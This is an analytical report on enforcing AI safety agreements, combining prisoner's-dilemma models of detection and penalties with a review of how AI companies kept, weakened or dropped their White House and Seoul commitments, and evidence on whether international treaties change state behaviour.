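In a prisoner's dilemma played once, breaking the agreement is always the better choice. Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* describes how this changes when the players expect to meet again. He invited experts to submit strategies to a computer tournament with the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0). The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's previous move. Axelrod concluded that cooperation depends less on trust than on how long the relationship is likely to last.

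A harsher rule is easier to analyse. Both parties hold back until one detects a breach by the other, and after that neither holds back again. Five quantities then decide whether restraint pays:

- T is what a party gets in a round by breaking the agreement alone (5 in the example);
- R is what each gets when both keep it (3);
- P is what each gets when both break it (1);
- d is the weight a party gives to the next round compared with the present one, between 0 and 1;
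- q is the chance, in each round, that the other party detects a breach.

A party that always keeps the agreement gets R in every round. Each round counts for d times as much as the one before, so the total is R + dR + d²R + …, which equals R/(1 − d). If R is 3 and d is 0.9, always keeping the agreement is worth 30.

Breaking the agreement once brings an extra T − R straight away, which is 2 in the example. If the other party notices, both get P instead of R from the next round onwards. Losing R − P in every later round is worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today, or 18 when d is 0.9. This loss occurs only with probability q, so restraint pays if

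q × d(R − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − R.

Rearranging gives the lowest detection chance that will do:

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P)).

A party that plans to cheat in every round until someone notices faces the same threshold. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a detection chance of about 11% is enough to deter cheating when d is 0.9, because the party has so much future cooperation to lose. When d is 0.6, the chance must be about 67%.

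A larger prize for cheating raises the threshold quickly:

| Weight on the next round (d) | Detection chance needed if T = 5 | Detection chance needed if T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 67% | No chance is high enough |
| 0.5 | 100% | No chance is high enough |

If detection is certain, the condition becomes d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Raising T from 5 to 9 therefore increases the required d from 0.5 to 0.75. Some companies patient enough to keep an ordinary safety pledge would break one that required them to give up the lead in AI.

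A fine can make up for weak detection. If someone can charge the breaker a fine F in the round after detection, on top of the end of mutual restraint, the fine must be at least

F ≥ (T − R)/(dq) − (R − P)/(1 − d).

When d is 0.6 and q is 0.3, the fine needed is about 6.1, three times the immediate gain of 2, because the cheat expects to escape 70% of the time. If the other party kept cooperating after a breach, the fine alone would have to deter cheating and would need to be about 11.1. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, add that the penalty only has to be at least as large as the breaker's gain, even if the harm to the victim is greater.

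### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation makes four assumptions that are doubtful for AI: the payoffs stay the same, nobody knows which round will be the last, the parties never mistake compliance for a breach, and they carry out the punishment.

If the players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it, because a breach can't be punished later. Axelrod explains that this also removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. Even an uncertain end matters, because d reflects both patience and the chance that the game continues. A company might give the next round a weight of 0.9 if the AI race were certain to continue. If it sees a one-in-three chance that the race will be over by then, its d falls to 0.6, and the detection chance needed to restrain it rises from 11% to 67%. Executives who believe that one company will soon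 win for good are therefore harder to restrain, however patient they are.

Slow detection has a similar effect. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) accounts for the delay before a state can detect and answer a breach, and finds that longer delays make agreements harder to enforce. In the example, a party that weights each year at 0.9 of the one before gives a payoff seven years away a weight of just under 0.5, so even certain detection would fail to deter it if detection took seven years.

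The value of q is also easy to overestimate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) assumes that a rational cheat will go where discovery is least likely, and concludes that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest part of the system. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared data centres but only 10% at secret ones, q is about 10%.

Detection is useful only if someone acts on it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves open what should happen after a violation is discovered. The American think tank NIPP (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to confront other states over breaches because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If governments detect half of all breaches and ignore half of those, the relevant q is the 25% chance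 that a breach is both detected and acted on.

False alarms can end an agreement even if everybody complies. If inspectors wrongly report a breach in 5% of rounds, a rule of permanent punishment will end the agreement after 20 rounds on average. Tit for Tat doesn't solve this, because one mistaken report can set off a long series of alternating retaliations. A rule that ends the punishment after a few rounds lets cooperation resume, but it also deters cheating less.

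Nobody has reliable values to put into these formulas for AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) derives a more general version of the result and applies its framework to labour markets and AI governance, but it does not measure how much the parties value the future or how likely a violation is to be detected. The formulas are better for comparing two designs than for predicting whether a particular agreement will hold.

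### When one breach gives a lasting lead

The calculation no longer supports restraint if a single breach puts the breaker permanently ahead. Suppose the breaker gets 5 in every later round, whatever the other party does. A breach is then worth 5/(1 − d) and restraint 3/(1 − d), so the breach is worth more at every value of d. Patience increases the incentive to breach, because a patient party values a permanent lead more. Detecting the breach afterwards deters nobody unless an outsider, such as a court, can still penalise the winner.

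In such a case, the outcome depends on whether others can respond before the lead becomes permanent. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work, it reaches the leader's frozen position after 12 months. Its payoff is 3.2 if it cheats and nobody catches it in time, 1.0 if the leader catches it in time, and 2.5 if it complies. A detection chance of about 32% within those 12 months is therefore enough to deter it. This is more reassuring about incentives than about safety, because a follower that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

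The 12 months shrink as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding computing power. After two years of full compliance, a secret programme would catch up in under six months. Inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more, and in Gan's main example the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. That date depends heavily on Gan's illustrative figures. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it means the agreement never starts. If the countries start level and any lead is decisive, no finite amount of monitoring will deter a breach.

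*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also treats the size of the first defector's lead as central. If the parties could check compliance almost in real time, a breach would have to produce a decisive result very quickly, perhaps within hours.

In Gan's model, the punishment itself may also fail. The leader is supposed to respond to cheating by racing again, but a race might be so dangerous that it would rather accept defeat. The people who most fear an AI race may therefore find it hardest to threaten one. In a scenario where racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, even perfect detection would not help at first, because the leader's threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause.

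### Inspection that endangers the inspected

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals usually can't deter cheating by inspecting everything, because inspections that would reveal cheating may also reveal how to defeat the inspected country.

In their model, an arms agreement requires that inspectors see enough that a state would expect to be caught if it cheated. But the inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would rather use the information to attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would save money by disarming.

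Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect and immediate detection would leave the monitoring state no worse off militarily than if it had never signed, and in practice even imperfect detection would be enough. Gan's more pessimistic result for equal rivals comes from a model in which detection takes time and the state being cheated has stopped its own programme in the meantime. Gan also counts only the financial cost of monitoring, so any danger from exposed secrets would make the pause he models even harder to agree on.

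The trade-off between verification and secrecy depends partly on what else inspectors would learn. They can monitor enriched uranium at a large civilian plant without learning much about a country's defences, but checking that nobody is turning the uranium into a bomb may require visits to many military bases. A company's data centre poses a similar problem, since counting chips reveals much less than reading the code used to train a model.

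One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed the inspectors although it had suspended its programmes by 1996, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

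Fear of a coup may not explain all of Iraq's resistance. Saddam also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, which permanent inspections would have made difficult. Still, recordings of his meetings show officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime, and most of the obstruction occurred at the sites where that danger was greatest. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in talks between the world wars and during the Cold War. The arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, which shows the cases are important but doesn't show how much of that arming the trade-off caused.

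A neutral inspector could ease the problem by reporting only whether a party had complied. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to report any breach and keep everything else secret. The CIA's conduct in Iraq made that trust harder to establish. The auditors in the White House's Joint Commitment keep each company's secrets by reporting to its own board, but this gives rivals no assurance that the company is keeping its word.

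### Other ways to change the payoffs

An agreement can also reward members for staying in. In the example with d at 0.6 and q at 0.3, a benefit worth about 2.4 per round deters cheating as much as a single fine of 6.1, provided a party loses the benefit permanently once others detect a breach. An AI agreement might offer early warnings about security flaws or access to shared research. In Gan's model, the pause is less risky and lasts about 25 months instead of 19 if both countries commit to doing the same amount of safety research.

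Such benefits work best when an agreement has several members. If there are only two, a breach ends the arrangement for both, but five companies could exclude a sixth and carry on. Members must also be able to withhold the benefit. They can't do this with published safety research, because a company that breaks its pledge can still read it.

Trade measures put pressure on countries that stay outside a treaty as well as on those that cheat. For instance, the ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members. Downs and colleagues mention that the United States enforced fishery and wildlife agreements on its own, under laws that allowed it to penalise offending countries. Governments could refuse to sell advanced chips to a country that rejected an AI agreement. Sellers such as Nvidia would lose sales and so have a reason to oppose the ban. If the losses are large enough, outsiders may doubt that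 the ban will last.

A deposit avoids having to collect a fine from a government or a powerful company. Each party pays a neutral body in advance and loses the money if it breaks the agreement. If a breach would gain a company $1 billion and others have a 30% chance of detecting it, the deposit would have to exceed $3.3 billion to deter the breach if there were no other penalty. Few companies would willingly tie up that much, and they would have to trust the body that judged whether they had complied.

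A company can also make its promise conditional on what a rival does. If company A pauses only while company B pauses, and A can see what B is doing, B cannot gain from A's restraint for long. B must then choose between mutual restraint, with a payoff of 3, and mutual breach, with a payoff of 1. A also loses little if B refuses to pause, which should make A more willing to offer the promise. But if A cannot observe B, the condition is as hard to enforce as the original promise.

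*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed, in which AI companies share an auditor. Each company would let the auditor test its models for dangerous capabilities, and would pause certain work if its own model or a competitor's failed. Because its rivals would pause too, a company could admit a problem without being overtaken. However, competition lawyers might object that one company's failed test would reduce its rivals' output.

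OpenAI made a different kind of conditional promise in its charter. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project with suitable values if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter does not define which projects qualify or how close they must be, so OpenAI would decide whether the condition had been met.

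A company can decide when to pause based on how close its rival is, instead of on what the rival has promised. In the two-company model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the follower always races, while the leader gets a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. The leader's plan doesn't rely on the follower holding back, so nobody has to verify that it does. This would be messier in practice, since the model assumes that safety research advances at a steady, known rate.

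*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a model of competing companies to the White House accord and finds that companies would not keep a voluntary pledge to slow down. In the model, audits that make safety research more productive reduce the risk, but companies respond by racing faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

### What design cannot settle

Parties have to agree on a design before it can bind them, and the conditions that help enforcement can make agreement harder. In Fearon's model, states that care more about the future are better at keeping agreements but bargain harder over the terms, because they will live with those terms for longer. Halving the rate at which states discount the future doubles the expected length of a deadlock in the model.

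Uneven terms are also harder to enforce, since the party with the worse deal has less to lose by breaking the agreement. This is a problem for a pause in AI development, which would freeze one side's lead. In Gan's model, if the leader expected 55% of the control in a renewed race instead of half, the follower would gain less from the pause, and it would last about 11 months instead of 19.

In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic political changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can create the uncertainty that leads adversaries to an agreement. A sceptic could go further and say that strong designs only reflect good intentions, because the governments that accept inspectors are those that already meant to comply. Fearon partly supports this worry because, like Downs and colleagues, he expects states to negotiate seriously only over deals they think will hold. Comparing strong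 designs with weak ones therefore has the same selection problem as comparing signatories with non-signatories. Better evidence would come from existing agreements whose penalties or monitoring changed while their membership stayed the same.

If design decides whether commitments hold, demanding commitments should hold more often when they meet the conditions below. Commitments that last for years without meeting these conditions, or collapse despite meeting them all, would count against the theory.

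1. The text defines a breach clearly enough for outsiders to recognise one.
2. Others can check the places where cheating would be easiest, without learning secrets that they could use against the party they are checking.
3. They can detect a breach and respond before the breaker gains a lead that they cannot reverse.
4. Someone has the power to penalise a breach and would rather do so than let it pass.
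5. The penalty, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, is larger than the gain from the breach.
6. The parties expect to deal with one another indefinitely, and each does better inside the agreement than outside it.

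## Whether AI companies have kept their commitments

AI companies have mostly kept their easier promises, though often in a weak form, and have loosened or dropped some of the most demanding ones. Their two main sets of commitments, from 2023 and 2024, made this likely because nobody had the power to penalise a breach and much of the wording was too vague for an outsider to recognise one.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of commitments on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists their eight promises, which range from security testing before release to research on society's greatest problems. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies agreed to start immediately and continue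 until regulations covered the same issues, but the promises had no deadlines. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could have released a weaker model without testing it and not broken its promises.

The second set, from the Seoul summit of May 2024, did have a deadline. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each framework had to include thresholds, chosen by the company itself, beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could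 not keep below those thresholds. The 16 original signatories included most of the leading American developers, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Four more joined later.

### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the first set of commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from their wording, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, agreeing 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

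The average score was 52% according to Wang and colleagues' published abstract, and 53% in the text of the paper. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the eight promises varied even more:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
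| Study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models through simulated attacks (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because half the companies make no models that produce audio or images and mostly got full marks by default. The other half averaged 84%.

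The bottom row, on protecting model weights, has two figures because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its maker's safeguards. The abstract gives an average of 17% for protecting them, with 11 companies at zero, and the text counts Palantir among the 11. But the detailed results give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%, still the lowest in the table.

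A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

The scores can miss breaches too. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* recounts a whistleblower's claim that the company planned GPT-4o's launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI reportedly rushed through the internal tests in a week. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told Transformer in 2024 that most were technically meeting most of their promises, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for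 example, paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Later signatories had less time to publish evidence, and this may matter for Apple, which had only five months. The difference in time explains little of the gap between the first two groups, because even the September signatories had 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which the promises already fitted the first group's business better.

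### The frameworks promised at Seoul

By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a safety framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This is the clearest breach in the record, because the commitment had a deadline and anyone could check whether a framework had been published.

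*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of the 12 frameworks that companies did publish. It uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best existing provisions from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, so higher scores were possible.

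These scores do not measure compliance, since the companies at Seoul did not promise to meet nuclear-industry standards, but some of the findings bear on it. The Seoul text required that it "be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify, and many relied on words such as "severe". The Seoul text also made a firm promise about pausing development, but most companies used phrases like "may consider". The 12 companies kept their promise to publish, but what many of them published was too vague to serve its purpose.

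Stelling and colleagues scored documents rather than conduct. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether a company follows its framework. Anthropic and G42 have promised outside reviews of their compliance. Anthropic's reviewers will check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

### Late

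xAI met the Seoul deadline only with a draft, which it published in February 2025 and said would apply to future models. It promised a revised version within three months, let that date pass without a public explanation, and published the new version in August.

Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 and published a six-page safety document about three weeks later. The company said that because the first release was experimental, documentation would follow when the model became generally available. The White House promise on public reporting had no deadline, so Google could argue that it had kept it. But the public was already using the model when the document appeared, so nobody could use it to judge beforehand whether the release was wise. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments,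 which Google denied.

Four developers agreed at the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let a government institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Anthropic's lapses in the first year of its framework were smaller. It disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It said the delay had allowed better tests, and it extended the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six. A company that discloses a three-day delay is probably taking its rules seriously, but Anthropic was also able to rewrite the rule it had broken.

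### Reworded

xAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were assessing them. Several provisions became weaker:

| Company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test its safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts fuller versions of its publications |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement "immediately" | It "may notify" law enforcement |
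| Google DeepMind | One threshold is a model that makes AI research much faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020–2024 | The threshold is a substantial acceleration "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | It will update its safety arguments through further testing | It may update them if it thinks this necessary |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does so |

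The companies may not have changed their internal practices, and some of the original terms may have been badly chosen. Google DeepMind also expanded its framework to cover manipulation and the models it uses internally. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain such changes publicly, so leaving them unexplained looks like a breach even if the new terms are sensible.

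Another kind of rewording lets a company relax its rules in response to rivals. Anthropic's original policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. In September 2025, Google DeepMind allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little risk beyond that of competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so the restriction might no longer apply once a rival has an equally dangerous model.

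The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, defends such clauses by arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. That is a fair point about any one company, but when several companies measure themselves against one another, each one that relaxes its safeguards gives the others a reason to do the same. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model above the thresholds made no exception for what rivals did, but a company that writes its own thresholds can build that exception into them.

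### Dropped

In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it would integrate the work into its wider research.

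OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend 20% of the computing power it then had on alignment research over four years. The promise is hard to classify as kept or broken because the four years run until July 2027. OpenAI's computing power has grown so much that 20% of the 2023 total would now be a small part of it. The company could still spend that much and say it had kept its word, but nobody outside could check this without detailed figures. Within a year of making the promise, OpenAI broke up the team it was meant for.

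Anthropic dropped a more important promise on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the commitment to pause training if safety procedures could not keep up. The policy, first published in September 2023, was the model for most other companies' frameworks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

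Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. The political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might also find it impossible to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting its models from the most capable government hackers. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also describes a prisoner's dilemma as a reason for withdrawing the promise. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

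The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither would apply in a close race with one careless rival, so the policy would not require a delay when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

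The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regard the revision as a broken promise, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it better for the company to admit this than to keep a commitment it would not follow. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on the risks of its models. But they think it could have made more promises that did not depend on what rivals did, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

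Anthropic published its reasons at length, as the Seoul text asks of a company that changes its approach. But it made the change "before we reach these higher levels", in its own words, and so before its promise could force it to stop. Other companies and governments cannot rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw just before it would have to act on it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. The companies received some bad publicity for this, including Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

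### Kept at some cost

In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, as its policy required. It built systems that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says it developed these systems to comply with its policy, which would mean that the promise led to them. It also says the cost was reasonable. In the same month, however, it narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It said the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

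In a second case, the Future of Life Institute notes, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The limits it defended were narrow, though. Anthropic, like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had gradually reversed an earlier ban on military uses. When journalists later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that such use would not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

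On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic's policy leaves it free to pause whenever it sees fit, so the delay may have been a new decision rather than the fulfilment of an old promise, which is the evidence a sceptic would ask for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's voluntary actions as steps towards the principles he wants in legislation.

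The harm to Anthropic from the delay is also uncertain. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, so investors apparently did not expect six weeks to do much damage. Anthropic also had a reputation to repair, because AI safety advocates who had once been close allies were increasingly criticizing it.

Anthropic has kept some of its softer promises. The new policy came with a public list of safety goals, which the company describes as targets rather than hard commitments. One was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its rewards programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result, so this is weaker evidence than an outside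 test would be.

### Whether the promises caused the conduct

Nobody can yet say whether the White House commitments changed what companies do. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only at one date, so their results don't show how signatories differed from other companies or how their practices changed. A researcher could apply the same 30 indicators to companies that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral, and to what the signatories had published by June 2023. That would show whether the signatories' practices changed, but not whether the commitments were the cause, because companies already inclined toward these practices may have been more likely to sign.

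The Seoul commitments allow a rough comparison. The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The highest possible score is 4.3. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and the panel applied demanding standards, so the order of the companies is more useful here than their grades.

| Company | Grade | Score | Signed at Seoul? | Full safety framework published? |
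|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes (Google) | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Yes | No |

The seven signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67, but the five American companies, all of which signed, account for the whole difference. The two non-American signatories average 0.61, slightly less than the two non-signatories, and none of these four companies has published a full framework. Among these nine companies, being American predicts a published framework better than having signed a promise to publish one. Nine companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and G42 and Naver, non-American signatories that are not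 in the index, did publish frameworks. The scores also slightly favour signatories, because one of the 37 indicators concerns the Seoul commitments themselves.

The timing of the frameworks is better evidence that the Seoul promise had an effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just as the Seoul deadline arrived. The European Union was drafting rules on frameworks at the time, so these companies might have written them eventually, but they probably would not all have finished in the same ten days without the deadline. The promise could not have caused the first frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all appeared before the summit. Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging the other two, which followed within months, although the UK government had also asked leading developers in autumn 2023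 to publish their safety policies.

The Seoul promise therefore probably led some companies to publish a safety framework, or at least to publish it sooner. It is much harder to establish whether the frameworks made their models any safer. It is also largely too late to isolate the promise's effect, because California and the European Union now require large developers to have safety frameworks. A company that publishes or improves one today may be doing so more because of the law than because of what it signed in 2024.

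## Whether treaties change what states do: the statistical evidence

Researchers can study far more treaties than AI pledges, but the selection effect makes their results hard to interpret too. The broadest review so far found that, on average, only treaties on trade and finance had a measurable effect in the intended direction. Detailed studies of individual treaties suggest that some others also change behaviour, though often by less than a simple comparison of members with non-members implies.

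### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all three built them. Hardly any member has done so. The treaty may have stopped members from building nuclear weapons, or the states that wanted them may have stayed out. Comparing how many members and non-members built them can't distinguish between these explanations.

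Medical researchers avoid the problem by deciding at random who gets a new drug. Nobody can assign countries to treaties at random, so political scientists try to correct for the differences afterwards, mostly in one of two ways.

Researchers who use matching pair each new treaty member with a non-member that closely resembled it before it joined, in traits such as wealth, trade and past conduct, and compare how the two behaved later. If there are many traits to match, they often combine them into a propensity score, the estimated chance that a country with those traits would join. But matching can account only for traits that someone has measured. If the government that joined already meant to change its policy and its match did not, researchers will wrongly credit the change to the treaty.

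A selection model is meant to account for hidden traits as well. It uses linked equations to predict whether a country joins a treaty and how it behaves. Suppose some countries join even though their measured traits made that unlikely, and also behave better than those traits predict. Something unmeasured, such as political will, probably explains both. The model estimates how strong this link is and removes its influence from the treaty's apparent effect. Researchers must assume how the hidden factors are distributed because they can't observe this, and a wrong assumption can badly distort the result.

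Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, describe a case in which matching failed a simple test. Two researchers had run an experiment on 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, and concluded that phone calls did not raise turnout. Another researcher used matching to correct for flaws in how the experiment was carried out, and concluded that the calls raised turnout by five percentage points. The original pair then used the same matching to compare two groups nobody had called, one from the call list and one from the control group. The calls could not have affected either group, yet the matching produced a turnout gap of 5.6 points. Matching could mislead in the same way in studies of treaties, since governments surely differ in more hidden ways than voters in one city.

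Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. If the countries with the dirtiest air are the most eager to join a treaty on air pollution, its members may have dirtier air than non-members even while the treaty is reducing their pollution. Comparing members with non-members will understate a treaty's effect if the treaty also changes what non-members do, for example by making a weapon disreputable everywhere.

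### The average over 53 treaties

*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) applies the methods of medical reviews to research on the effects of treaties. Hoffman writes in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders) that the team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that quantified the effect of a treaty between more than two countries, but only 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results.

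The review covered 53 treaties. The counts below come from Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

| Policy area | Treaties | Treaties with an enforcement mechanism | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Intended effect |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No significant effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No significant effect in any of the four areas |

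The word "failed" in the title is stronger than these results justify. An average that does not differ significantly from zero may mean that the treaties had no effect or that there was too little evidence to detect one. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, allows for both possibilities.

The team's method of combining the studies adds to the uncertainty. Child labour, trade flows and emissions have no common unit, so the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). If a treaty cuts some harm by 2% and the standard error is 1%, the z-statistic is 2. With four times as much data of the same kind, the standard error would fall to about 0.5% and the z-statistic would rise to 4, although the treaty's effect was the same. This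 could make trade treaties look more effective relative to others, since economists can often compare thousands of pairs of countries.

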